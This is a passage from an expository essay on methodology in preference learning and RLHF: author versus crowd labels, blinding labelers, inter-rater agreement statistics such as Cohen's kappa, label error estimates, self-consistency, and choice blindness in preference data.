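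A more likely explanation is that the two teams built different simple models and trained them differently. Kim and colleagues used a single network with two layers. Yuan and colleagues used three layers, combined three copies of the network and limited the range of its output. They also took their version of IQL from a different software library. The two teams' scores differed by six points even for policies that learned from the benchmark's own reward, which uses no labels.

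The number of labels may also have differed. Kim and colleagues gave 100 labels for each medium maze and 1,000 for each large one. The main text of *Uni-RLHF* reports 2,000 pairs per task for its Atari games but gives no count for the mazes. Its averages come from three runs, while Kim and colleagues used eight. Because the queries, reward model, training code and possibly the number of labels changed along with the labeler, comparing the published scores can't isolate the labeler's effect. That would require collecting crowd labels for Kim and colleagues' original queries and running the original code on them.

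The walking and hopping tasks look more suspicious at first. On the four that Kim and colleagues used, the simple model scored 79.6 with scripted labels and the transformer scored 80.1. With author labels, the simple model fell to 62.4 and the transformer rose to 83.7. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that scripted teachers are a poor substitute for people, whose judgements depend on context that the simple model misses. One would also expect this result if the authors' labels happened to suit their own model. When Yuan and colleagues used crowd labels for the same four datasets, the simple model averaged about 89.5 and the transformer 74.9.

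But nearly all of this comes from one Hopper dataset. On it, the simple model scored 11.6 with author labels and 87.1 with crowd labels, while the transformer scored 84.5 and 22.7. The simple model's score of 11.6 has a standard deviation of 30 across the eight runs, so training on this dataset was clearly erratic. Without this dataset, the transformer's lead shrinks from 21 points to four with author labels, and it leads by two with crowd labels. The remaining difference between the two sets of labels is too small to show a problem with the author labels, but the transformer's remaining advantage on these tasks is also small.

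### When author labels are good enough

Kim and colleagues were right that their knowledge was useful. In one of their maze examples, the scripted teacher preferred the robot closer to the goal, even though it had flipped over. The human labeler chose the robot that was still on its feet. Someone who has worked with such robots sees at once that the flipped one won't get any closer, while an outsider might need this explained.

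Outside labelers also cost more than their hourly rate suggests, because some of their data is unusable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost 19 of 49 people in their training experiment and discarded 33 of 60 in their experiment on the wording of the question. Dandekar and colleagues could use data from only 146 of their 259 participants. An author can label 100 pairs in a morning to see whether an idea works at all, and discard the labels if it doesn't, so recruiting outside labelers for every failed prototype would be a waste.

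Author labels can also be enough for a published result if the claim is that something is possible. The double backflip shows that 300 labels from somebody can teach a simulated robot to turn over twice in one jump. Anyone can count the rotations in the video, so it doesn't matter how much the labeler wanted to see them. As with the single backflip, though, the result doesn't show whether an outsider could do the same.

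A claim that the baseline, a simple reward model, cannot learn the double backflip needs an experiment in which it had as good a chance as the new method. One failure with labels from people who expected it to fail isn't enough, because they might have stopped too soon or given it labels that only their own model could use.

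## Does hiding the algorithm behind each query remove the bias?

A labeler who doesn't know which method produced a clip can't deliberately take more care over one method's queries than another's. Hiding the source takes little more than software that shuffles the clips. It removes some of the ways an author's labels can favour the author's method, but not all.

### How RIME's authors mixed two methods' queries

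*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for hiding the source of training labels. RIME, the paper's method for filtering out wrong labels, drops labels that conflict strongly with its reward model's predictions and reverses any that the model gave a probability below one in a thousand. The researchers compared RIME with PEBBLE, the older method it builds on.

For each labeler, the researchers started one RIME run and one PEBBLE run at the same time. Each run trained its robot for a while, saved pairs of segments as short animations and paused. Once both had paused, the researchers pooled and shuffled the pairs. The labeler then labeled them without knowing which method any pair came from. Software returned each label to the run that had produced the pair, and both runs continued until the next pause.

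The labellers were five students from unrelated subjects who knew nothing about robotics. The researchers told them only that the aim was to train Hopper to do backflips. Each student provided all the labels for two runs, so no run mixed different people's standards. The experiment used 100 labels in sessions of 10. If those figures are for each method, as elsewhere in the paper, each student judged 200 pairs in about five minutes of actual labelling, or 1.5 seconds per pair.

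RIME significantly outperformed PEBBLE, and its robots learned to do several backflips in a row. The comparison covers only one task and five student labelers, but the students could hardly have caused the difference by neglecting PEBBLE's clips. The paper's acknowledgements thank three people for helping with annotation and reviewing drafts, but don't say whether they were among the five students. If they were, they may have wanted RIME to win, and shuffling is most useful when labelers favor one algorithm.

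Cheng and colleagues also found that nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function for backflips that experts had written by hand. The researchers call this an error rate, which assumes that the function was right about every pair. If all the disagreements were random slips, as likely on easy pairs as on close ones, 100 labels would carry no more information than about four clean ones, and it would be surprising if four labels could teach a robot to do backflips. In the paper's simulations, RIME failed at a running task when a program flipped 40% of the labels at random.

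More likely, many of the disagreements were over nearly equal pairs or reflected a different idea of a good backflip. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) shows two clips from another simulated robot task and reports that, in comparisons like this one, most labelers preferred the clip with the lower true reward, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

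### Fatigue, practice and changing standards

Shuffling or interleaving the arms' queries would be worthwhile even if the labeler knew the source of every clip, because people label differently at different times and mixing the queries spreads those changes over all the arms.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows crowd workers who each classified 200 images in a row. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, got worse in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these workers from 2,571 because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

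Suppose a labeler gets tired and their error rate rises steadily from 5% to 15% over a session. If they label all the new method's queries first, the average error rate is 7.5% for the new method's labels and 12.5% for the baseline's. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, each baseline label carries about 22% less information than each of the new method's. If the queries are interleaved, both methods' labels have an error rate of about 10%.

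A labeler's standards can also shift from one day to the next. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked items from research papers as annoying or not. One marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. If each batch had come from a different system, the second system would have seemed nearly twice as annoying. But the items were in random order, so the change affected all groups of papers about equally. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state also distort preference labels systematically.

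With real robots, the equipment can change too. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts but later, after an unrelated change to the lab, in none of eight from identical starting conditions. Testing one policy before the change and a rival after it would have led to a badly wrong conclusion. In the robot tests for *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator ran every policy from one starting position, in random order and without knowing which was which, before moving to the next position. This spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about evenly across the policies.

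Interleaving doesn't reduce the total number of errors, and it may let one arm affect the labels for another. A student who has just watched one robot complete a backflip may expect more of the other, and call two of its feeble hops a tie instead of picking the better one.

### A blinded comparison of finished policies

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used blinding for its evaluation labels. In the study, a simulated robot drives around obstacles to a goal. Each of the 350 training queries recorded which of two drives a person preferred and the reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The study tested whether a reward model improves if it has to predict the reasons as well as the choice. It also tested regularization, which here means penalizing rewards that are very large or change abruptly.

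Three labelers then compared matched pairs of drives by the finished policies. The drives appeared as A and B in random order, with the policies' identities and rewards hidden. Labelers could skip a pair. The researchers matched the choices to the policies only afterwards. In the table, the weight is how strongly the learned reward counted in training, and the ranges are standard deviations across the three labelers.

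| What the reward model learned from | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 | Reached the goal, weight 0.1 | Reached the goal, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33.1 ± 6.4% | 23.1 ± 4.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65.4 ± 7.2% | 66.6 ± 4.7% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Preferences with regularization | 68.3 ± 8.1% | 81.8 ± 4.1% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Preferences and reasons with regularization | 67.2 ± 5.1% | 80.0 ± 4.7% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

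Adding reasons to a model that learned only from preferences made its policies much more popular. But regularization alone, a simple alternative, did at least as well, and adding reasons to a regularized model changed the preference rate by less than two points. This lukewarm result for the paper's main idea makes it easier to believe that the labelers weren't simply rewarding the new method.

The paper doesn't state which policy each percentage is measured against, but it appears to have been the preference-only policy. At the lower weight, the other three rates average 67.0%, which would leave 33.0% for the preference-only policy, close to the reported 33.1%. If that policy was the baseline, nobody directly compared regularization alone with regularization plus reasons, the comparison that would show whether the reasons are worth collecting.

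Nayak and colleagues also don't say who the three labelers were, how many pairs they judged or how many they skipped. The blinding matters much more if the labelers were authors.

### Recognising a method without its name

A drive can reveal which algorithm produced it. At the higher weight, the policy trained with both reasons and regularization left an average gap of 2.18 at its closest approach to an obstacle or unsafe area, compared with 1.78 for the preference-only policy. Someone who knew what the researchers hoped to achieve might take a wide gap as a sign of the new method. Labelers can't simply ignore the gap, though, because it is also a good reason to prefer a drive.

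An author who has spent months watching a robot may recognize its gait. Removing the method names, as Kim and colleagues did when they judged their own maze robots, therefore protects less against bias when the labeler is an author than when the labeler is a stranger.

Language models have recognisable habits too. In a blinded test for *Forty Questions* (2026), a program identified all ten models, which were hidden behind random code names, from their one-word answers to more than 90 questions. With only ten models, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 69% to 100%. The program also had a profile of each model's usual answers and saw far more answers than a labeler would. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard of anonymous comparisons, discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. That rule doesn't help when a labeler recognises a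 model by its style, which *InterPol* (2026) warns can happen.

How well people recognise a source depends on the material. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers did no better than chance at telling AI haiku from human haiku. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists were well above chance at telling language models' answers from therapists' answers. An author faces the slightly different task of telling one model from another, and has had far more practice with one of them.

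Blinding may fail to remove bias even if the labeler doesn't recognise any of the outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked that same answer. When the researchers revealed the names for a subset of the questions, this self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places.

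The models may have recognised their own style, or they may have preferred it without recognising it, since whatever leads a model to write in a certain way could also lead it to prefer such writing. Similarly, an author who has adjusted a system until its answers pleased them will probably still prefer those answers when the algorithm's name is hidden.

Names can affect AI judges' choices. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own text 46.7% of the time without names and 60% of the time with them.

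### What the screen shows and what the authors decide

The labelling screen can influence a label without naming any method. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to label 400 queries about a simulated robot arm opening a window. Above each clip, the screen showed the total reward the arm earned in it. The researchers offered this number only as a guide for ambiguous pairs, because they wanted the volunteers to avoid ties.

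This makes the labels partly the work of a scripted teacher. A volunteer with no opinion on a pair could choose by the number, which came from the reward function that the system was supposed to learn from people. The volunteers didn't always follow the number, since they preferred some lower-scoring clips. But a task without a known reward has no such number to show, so the experiment is weaker evidence about those tasks than the phrase "real human feedback" suggests.

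The number might also help a volunteer tell the methods apart. The new method learned faster than PEBBLE, so its clips would tend to have higher totals after the early stages. Cao and colleagues don't mention hiding which method a query came from.

Blinding the labeler also leaves the authors free to choose the task, the instructions, the exclusions and the stopping point. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) describes robot tests in which the operator saw only an anonymous code for each policy. The researchers excluded five sets of trials before scoring them because they couldn't reliably reproduce the starting layouts, so the scores couldn't have influenced that decision. After the first blinded sittings, they tested two more policies and added three new sets of trials. They may have had good reasons, but blinding the operator doesn't prevent authors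 from extending a study because of its early results.

The obvious remedy is to fix these decisions in advance. For *Mulligan*, the researchers specified the criteria for success beforehand and, in simulation, always evaluated the policy at a training step they had already chosen. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that the person who designs a behaviour write the criteria for success and that someone else judge whether the behaviour meets them. The second person is more likely to notice when the criteria are ambiguous, because they can't fill the gaps with what the designer meant. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators set up the scene and choose the task without knowing which two policies they will compare, so a developer can't pick tasks that suit their own policy.

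### How much difference does knowing the source make?

The best measurements come from medicine, where Hróbjartsson and colleagues conducted a series of meta-analyses of trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, comparing the two kinds of assessment. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports matching results for subjective outcomes.

For yes-or-no judgements, unblinded assessment exaggerated the treatment's effect, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors would have found a bad outcome in half of the patients in both groups, unblinded assessors would find one in only 39% of treated patients, making a useless treatment look effective. For ratings on a scale, the exaggeration was 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated patient would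 then appear better off than a randomly chosen untreated one about 56% of the time, even if the treatment did nothing.

According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors overrated patients in the treatment group. An author who finds small reasons to prefer their own method in close cases would make much the same mistake.

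Other medical evidence shows little or no effect. The same review pooled four studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes and found a ratio of 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers 858 trials and gives a ratio of 1.00 for assessor blinding, and almost the same for subjective outcomes alone. But that study concerns side effects, over which an assessor who hopes that a drug works may have less influence.

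Many of these analyses compare blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may also differ in their patients or quality. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor within one trial avoids this problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore rates the certainty of the exaggeration found within trials as moderate for yes-or-no outcomes, and the certainty of comparisons between trials as low. But researchers may be most likely to use both kinds of assessor when they already suspect bias, so the within-trial figures could be too high for an average trial. In biology, Holman and colleagues reported in 2015 that studies without blinding tend to find larger effects, again mostly by comparing different studies.

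These results apply best to evaluation labels, where a person who hopes for one outcome makes a subjective judgement about it. They apply poorly to training queries that show two segments from the same arm, because neither answer favors the author's method. The size of the bias may also differ, because a medical assessor usually rates one patient at a time, while a labeler has to choose between two outputs seen together.

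No published study appears to have measured the effect directly in preference learning, by having authors judge the same queries with the method names shown and hidden. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. In that study, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between a text by a person and one by a language model. Some saw no source, some saw the true source, and some saw the sources swapped. Each figure in the table is the share of about 1,800 judgements that favoured the text actually written by a person.

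| Task | Source hidden | True source shown | Sources swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing a paragraph | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The name on a text moved the result by 15 to 22 points even though the texts were the same, which is enough to turn a clear loss into a clear win. These workers had no stake in either text, and their bias was a general preference for human writing, so the numbers don't measure how strongly an author favours their own method. An author might be less biased, because they know they should be impartial, or more biased, because they care about the result.

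### Testing whether the blinding worked

Researchers can test whether the algorithm is really hidden by asking labelers to guess which one produced each output. Suppose the two algorithms are equally good and labelers guess correctly 57% of the time. A labeler who ignored quality and always chose the output they believed was the author's would give the author's algorithm a 57% win rate. Bias could therefore add at most seven points to the expected 50%, provided labelers guessed as well as they could. A hundred guesses are too few to reliably distinguish 57% from chance, so a useful test needs several hundred.

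Zhu and colleagues asked workers in the hidden-source condition to guess which text a person had written. The workers were right about half the time for rephrasing and argument and about 57% of the time for summaries, so the blinding worked almost perfectly on the first two tasks and reasonably well on the third.

Labelers can often guess correctly which algorithm produced an output without recognising it. If they expect the new method to be better, they will guess that it produced the output they prefer, and they will often be right if it is better. Zhu and colleagues found that workers' guesses and preferences were related even though the guesses were mostly no better than chance. Asking labelers what gave the source away, or looking only at pairs they called equal, would help to separate recognition from guesses based on quality.

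It also matters when researchers ask labelers to guess the source. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students saw two answers and said on the same page which looked more human and which they preferred. The researchers told them to treat the questions separately. This design suits a study of how human the answers seem, but in a test of blinding it could prompt labelers to look for the source while choosing. It would be safer to collect all the preference labels first, then show a sample of the pairs again and ask labelers to guess the source.

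Swapping the method names would measure the bias. A colleague could show an author 400 pairs of outputs with method names attached, and secretly swap the names on a random half. If the author's method won 60% of the pairs with true names and 50% of those with swapped names, the names would shift its win rate by about five points in each direction. The author would have to agree beforehand to some deception, but the experiment would need no outside labelers and could take less than a day.

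## What does inter-rater agreement show?

Many papers support their labels by reporting inter-rater agreement, which is how often different labelers gave the same label to the same query. Agreement is a good measure of whether a second person would give the same answer, but a much weaker measure of whether that answer is right, and it can rise when labelers share a bias.

### Agreement beyond chance

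The simplest figure is raw agreement:

p_o = queries with matching labels / queries that both people labelled

Two people who click at random between two outputs still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the share of the time one labeler gives that answer multiplied by the share for the other labeler. Kappa is 1 when the labelers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

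Suppose two labelers agree on 70% of queries, and each chooses output A half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

Two labelers can agree on most queries because both usually prefer the same method, even if they barely agree on where that method loses. Suppose they agree on 78% of queries, and each prefers the new method's output 85% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.14. Out of 100 queries, both choose the new method on 74, both choose the baseline on four, and they split on the other 22. Each labeler prefers the baseline on 15 queries, and the other agrees on only four of those.

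Kappa also depends on how the researchers record the labels. If the two methods appear on the left and right in random order, each labeler chooses the left side about half the time. If the researchers recorded "left" or "right" instead of the method, the same clicks would give a kappa of 0.28 / 0.50, or 0.56.

A low kappa doesn't always mean careless labelling. Two labelers who each make independent mistakes on 5% of queries get a kappa of 0.81 if each method is better on half the queries, but only 0.45 if one method is better on 95% of them. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two people agreed on 97.75% of judgements. But they gave the same answer to almost every item, so chance agreement was 97.77% and kappa was −0.010. In another check, one person accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, for a kappa of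 zero. Such figures give almost no evidence about whether the two people would recognise the same exceptions.

Studies with more than two labelers often use Fleiss' kappa. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but averages agreement over all pairs of labelers and calculates chance agreement from everyone's answers combined. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or when the answers form a scale, so that "slightly better" against "much better" counts as a smaller disagreement than preferring A against preferring B. For two labelers, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa treats scales similarly.

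### From agreement to error

If every query has a correct answer, agreement can give an estimate of the label error rate. Suppose two labelers each make a mistake with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², so ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. For 73% agreement, 2a − 1 is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and ε is about 16%. The other solution, about 84%, would mean that both people were usually wrong.

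The quantity (1 − 2ε)² also measured the information in a noisy label. So when two methods are about equally good, labels with 73% agreement carry about 46% as much information about the win rate as error-free labels would. When choices are evenly split, Cohen's kappa also equals (1 − 2ε)².

The estimate is wrong if the two people differ in accuracy. If one of them never made a mistake, 73% agreement would mean the other was wrong 27% of the time.

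The formula is also wrong if some queries are much harder than others. Suppose two labelers always get the same 60% of the queries right and guess on the rest. They agree 80% of the time, which the formula converts to an error rate of 11%. The real error rate is 20% if the hard queries have correct answers, and zero if they have none because the outputs are equally good.

Agreement is most misleading when labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 20% of queries the worse answer sounds more confident, and both labelers choose it. On the other 80%, each labeler independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. They agree on about 86% of queries, and the formula, which assumes all mistakes are independent, gives an error rate of 8%, but 28% of the labels are wrong.

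### Who agreed with whom

Agreement between two hired labelers measures something different from agreement between a labeler and a researcher. Researchers began to track the second kind closely after *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reported a disappointingly low rate. When asked to choose the best of four texts, its authors and hired labelers made the same choice only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

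Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers to judge summaries of Reddit posts as the researchers did. For some comparisons, they showed new labelers which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference is not good evidence that labelers predicted a researcher's choice better than other researchers did, but the labelers were probably not much worse.

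The difficulty of the comparisons mattered at least as much as who judged them. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time. The formula would convert 95% agreement into an error rate below 3%, but it assumes independent judgments, and the researchers' judgments were no longer independent after discussion.

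In the training data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers had all made independent errors at the 17% rate these figures imply, the majority would have agreed with researchers about 78% of the time. The close match suggests that averaging can remove much of the disagreement, but it can't reveal mistakes that labelers and researchers share.

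*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported only agreement between labelers for its chatbot-style models. The screened contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Passing the test evidently didn't guarantee higher agreement, though the test was partly about recognising harmful content.

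Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found about 63% agreement between crowd workers and Anthropic researchers on some 320 queries. They had checked the crowd workers' writing but had not selected them for agreement. They suspected that these queries were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

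The 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers is compatible with very different error rates. If the two groups were equally accurate and made errors independently, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Im and Li cite a similar rate, more than 25%, for one of Anthropic's datasets. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would be wrong 37% of the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, infers noise of only 10% to 15% from the same 63%, which is hard to reconcile with either calculation.

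Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on crowd workers' labels, and it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. One would expect this if the model had averaged out some of the workers' random errors.

### Ties and discarded queries

Handling ties differently can change an agreement figure by more than 20 points. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Two people judged each pair and could choose A, B or neither. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

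The two labelers gave the same answer 59% of the time, or 81% if "neither" counts as compatible with any answer. Stiennon and colleagues dropped every comparison on which either person was indifferent. Based on the published shares, the same rule would give about 72% here, which matches their figure for two labelers. The whole difference between 59% and 72% could therefore come from how "neither" answers are counted, so it doesn't show that the students were worse labelers.

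Ties are also more common where the outputs are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled comparisons of models, but 21.1% where neither model had a clear lead. Dropping ties therefore removes mostly hard queries and gives a best-case figure for agreement. In *ReFigBench* (2026), an AI judge matched 72.4% of human labels where people had chosen a winner, but only about 51% when ties counted as a third answer.

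Removing disagreements makes any dataset look more reliable, even though the labelers are no better. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, exact agreement rose from 59% to 67%, and weighted kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 for preferences across several media, labeled by a small group of PhD students. The researchers discarded 15% of the samples because the students reached no consensus on them. If they calculated alpha after that, the students' agreement on the full set of samples was lower.

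Other recent figures vary for similar reasons. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of chatbot answers, with ties allowed. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 95%, partly because the two items in many pairs differed widely in quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the beauty of images, and all five agreed on 42.4% of pairs.

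*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 with quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Dsouza and Kovatchev got 0.43 with the same weights when they accounted for the strength of each preference. The studies used different labelers, instructions and queries, so the gap can't be attributed to better labelers alone. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of answers to questions about images, new instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

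The table collects the main figures. Those with ± include the margins that the papers report.

| Study | Who was compared | Agreement | Ties and discarded queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 72% | Dropped if either person was indifferent |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | 77 ± 2% | Dropped if either person was indifferent |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | Dropped if either person was indifferent |
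| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who supplied training labels | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate, unscreened labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% | Treatment of ties not given with the figure |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers with researchers | About 63% | Dataset leaves out ties and the weakest preferences |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Labelers with each other | 59%, weighted κ = 0.40 | "Neither" against A or B counts as disagreement |
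| *TaP* | Labelers with each other | Nearly 80% | Ties allowed |
| *Omni-Reward* | Labelers with each other | α = 0.701 | 15% of samples removed for lack of consensus |
| *Multimodal RewardBench* | Three labelers per query | 75% without disagreement | Three-way splits and majority ties removed |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Labelers with each other | Weighted κ = 0.890 | Near misses on the scale cost little |
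| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Five experts | Fleiss' κ = 0.373 | Ties allowed |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Labelers with each other | 95%, κ = 0.85 | Labels record only a choice of one side |

### Why people can agree and be wrong

Labelers often share habits. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. If two workers are impressed by a link and don't click on it, they will agree with each other and both reward a made-up source.

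Instructions can produce agreement too. If researchers told everyone to choose the longer answer, agreement would be close to perfect, but the labels would measure length. Better instructions can also make labels more accurate, as may well have happened in *Multimodal RewardBench*, but agreement would have risen whether or not accuracy improved. *Reward Lightning* (2026) repeated a calibration exercise for its video preferences until agreement stabilised. This is a sensible way to get everyone to apply the same standard, but it doesn't test whether the standard is right.

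Selecting labelers has a similar effect. *Llama 2* (2023) admitted only labelers who had matched the research team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 test questions, so high agreement between those labelers and the team is partly a result of the hiring rule.

When one author gives all the labels, there is no inter-rater agreement to report. Two co-authors can measure their agreement, but they have probably written the instructions together, watched the same failures and argued about the same examples. They also both want the same method to win.

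That shared hope can raise agreement. In the earlier example of 100 queries, 60 are clear and split evenly between the methods, and 40 are close. Two impartial people who have to choose will agree on the 60 clear queries and about half of the close ones, so they agree about 80% of the time and report a win rate of about 50%. Two co-authors who give every close query to their own method agree 100% of the time and report a win rate of 70%. A co-author's agreement with an outsider who doesn't know the methods would be lower but more informative.

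### When the same person answers twice

A lone author can still measure intra-rater consistency by labelling some of the same queries again later. If each person's answers vary independently from one occasion to the next, two people's agreement with each other can't exceed the average of their agreement with themselves on the same queries.

That limit can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people asked their own questions and compared two chatbot answers, one of which drew on remembered facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If the inconsistencies came from independent errors, the error rate under the formula would be 20% on each occasion.

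People repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance in a sample this small. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, which is reasonable but makes the test easier.

How a question is asked can affect preference labels as much as who answers it. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people choose between answers directly and, at another time, score each answer separately from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a person's two scores matched their direct choice 60% of the time, barely above the 59% agreement between different people. By weighted kappa, people were more consistent with themselves than with each other (0.50 against 0.40), because fewer of their mismatches were reversals. Only about a quarter of the most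 disputed items were the same in both formats, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the way the question is asked.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful a request is. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

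| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Overall rate | Median rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile. Both could be right if people with many similar pairs were much more consistent than people with few, or if the median leaves out people who had no inconsistent pairs. The overall rate seems safer to quote. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer, so some of the others may reflect real differences in the prompts or answers. But a few of the identical cases are hard to justify. For example, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

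The overall rate for PluriHarms probably overstates inconsistency, because the researchers judged that in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29.2% of the comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

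These errors may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets also record scores rather than choices between two outputs, so the rates don't apply directly to preference labels.

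Some researchers weight people's answers by consistency. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to those who answer the same way both times. This should reduce the effect of careless clicking, but it would not correct for an author who favours their own method in every close case, because that author would be consistent.

### Not noticing a swapped choice

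In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed only one answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

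People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 182 (91%, 95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%) passed without comment, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. In 42 of these 182 cases, the participants' reasons drew on the answer they had rejected. In 69, the reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, even though a different one was in front of them. In the remaining 71, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Language models sorted the reasons, with some manual checks, so the exact split is less certain than the detection rate.

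Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine who had raised no objection described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the original choices were probably also weak preferences. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and it's easy to forget which of two similar answers you chose.

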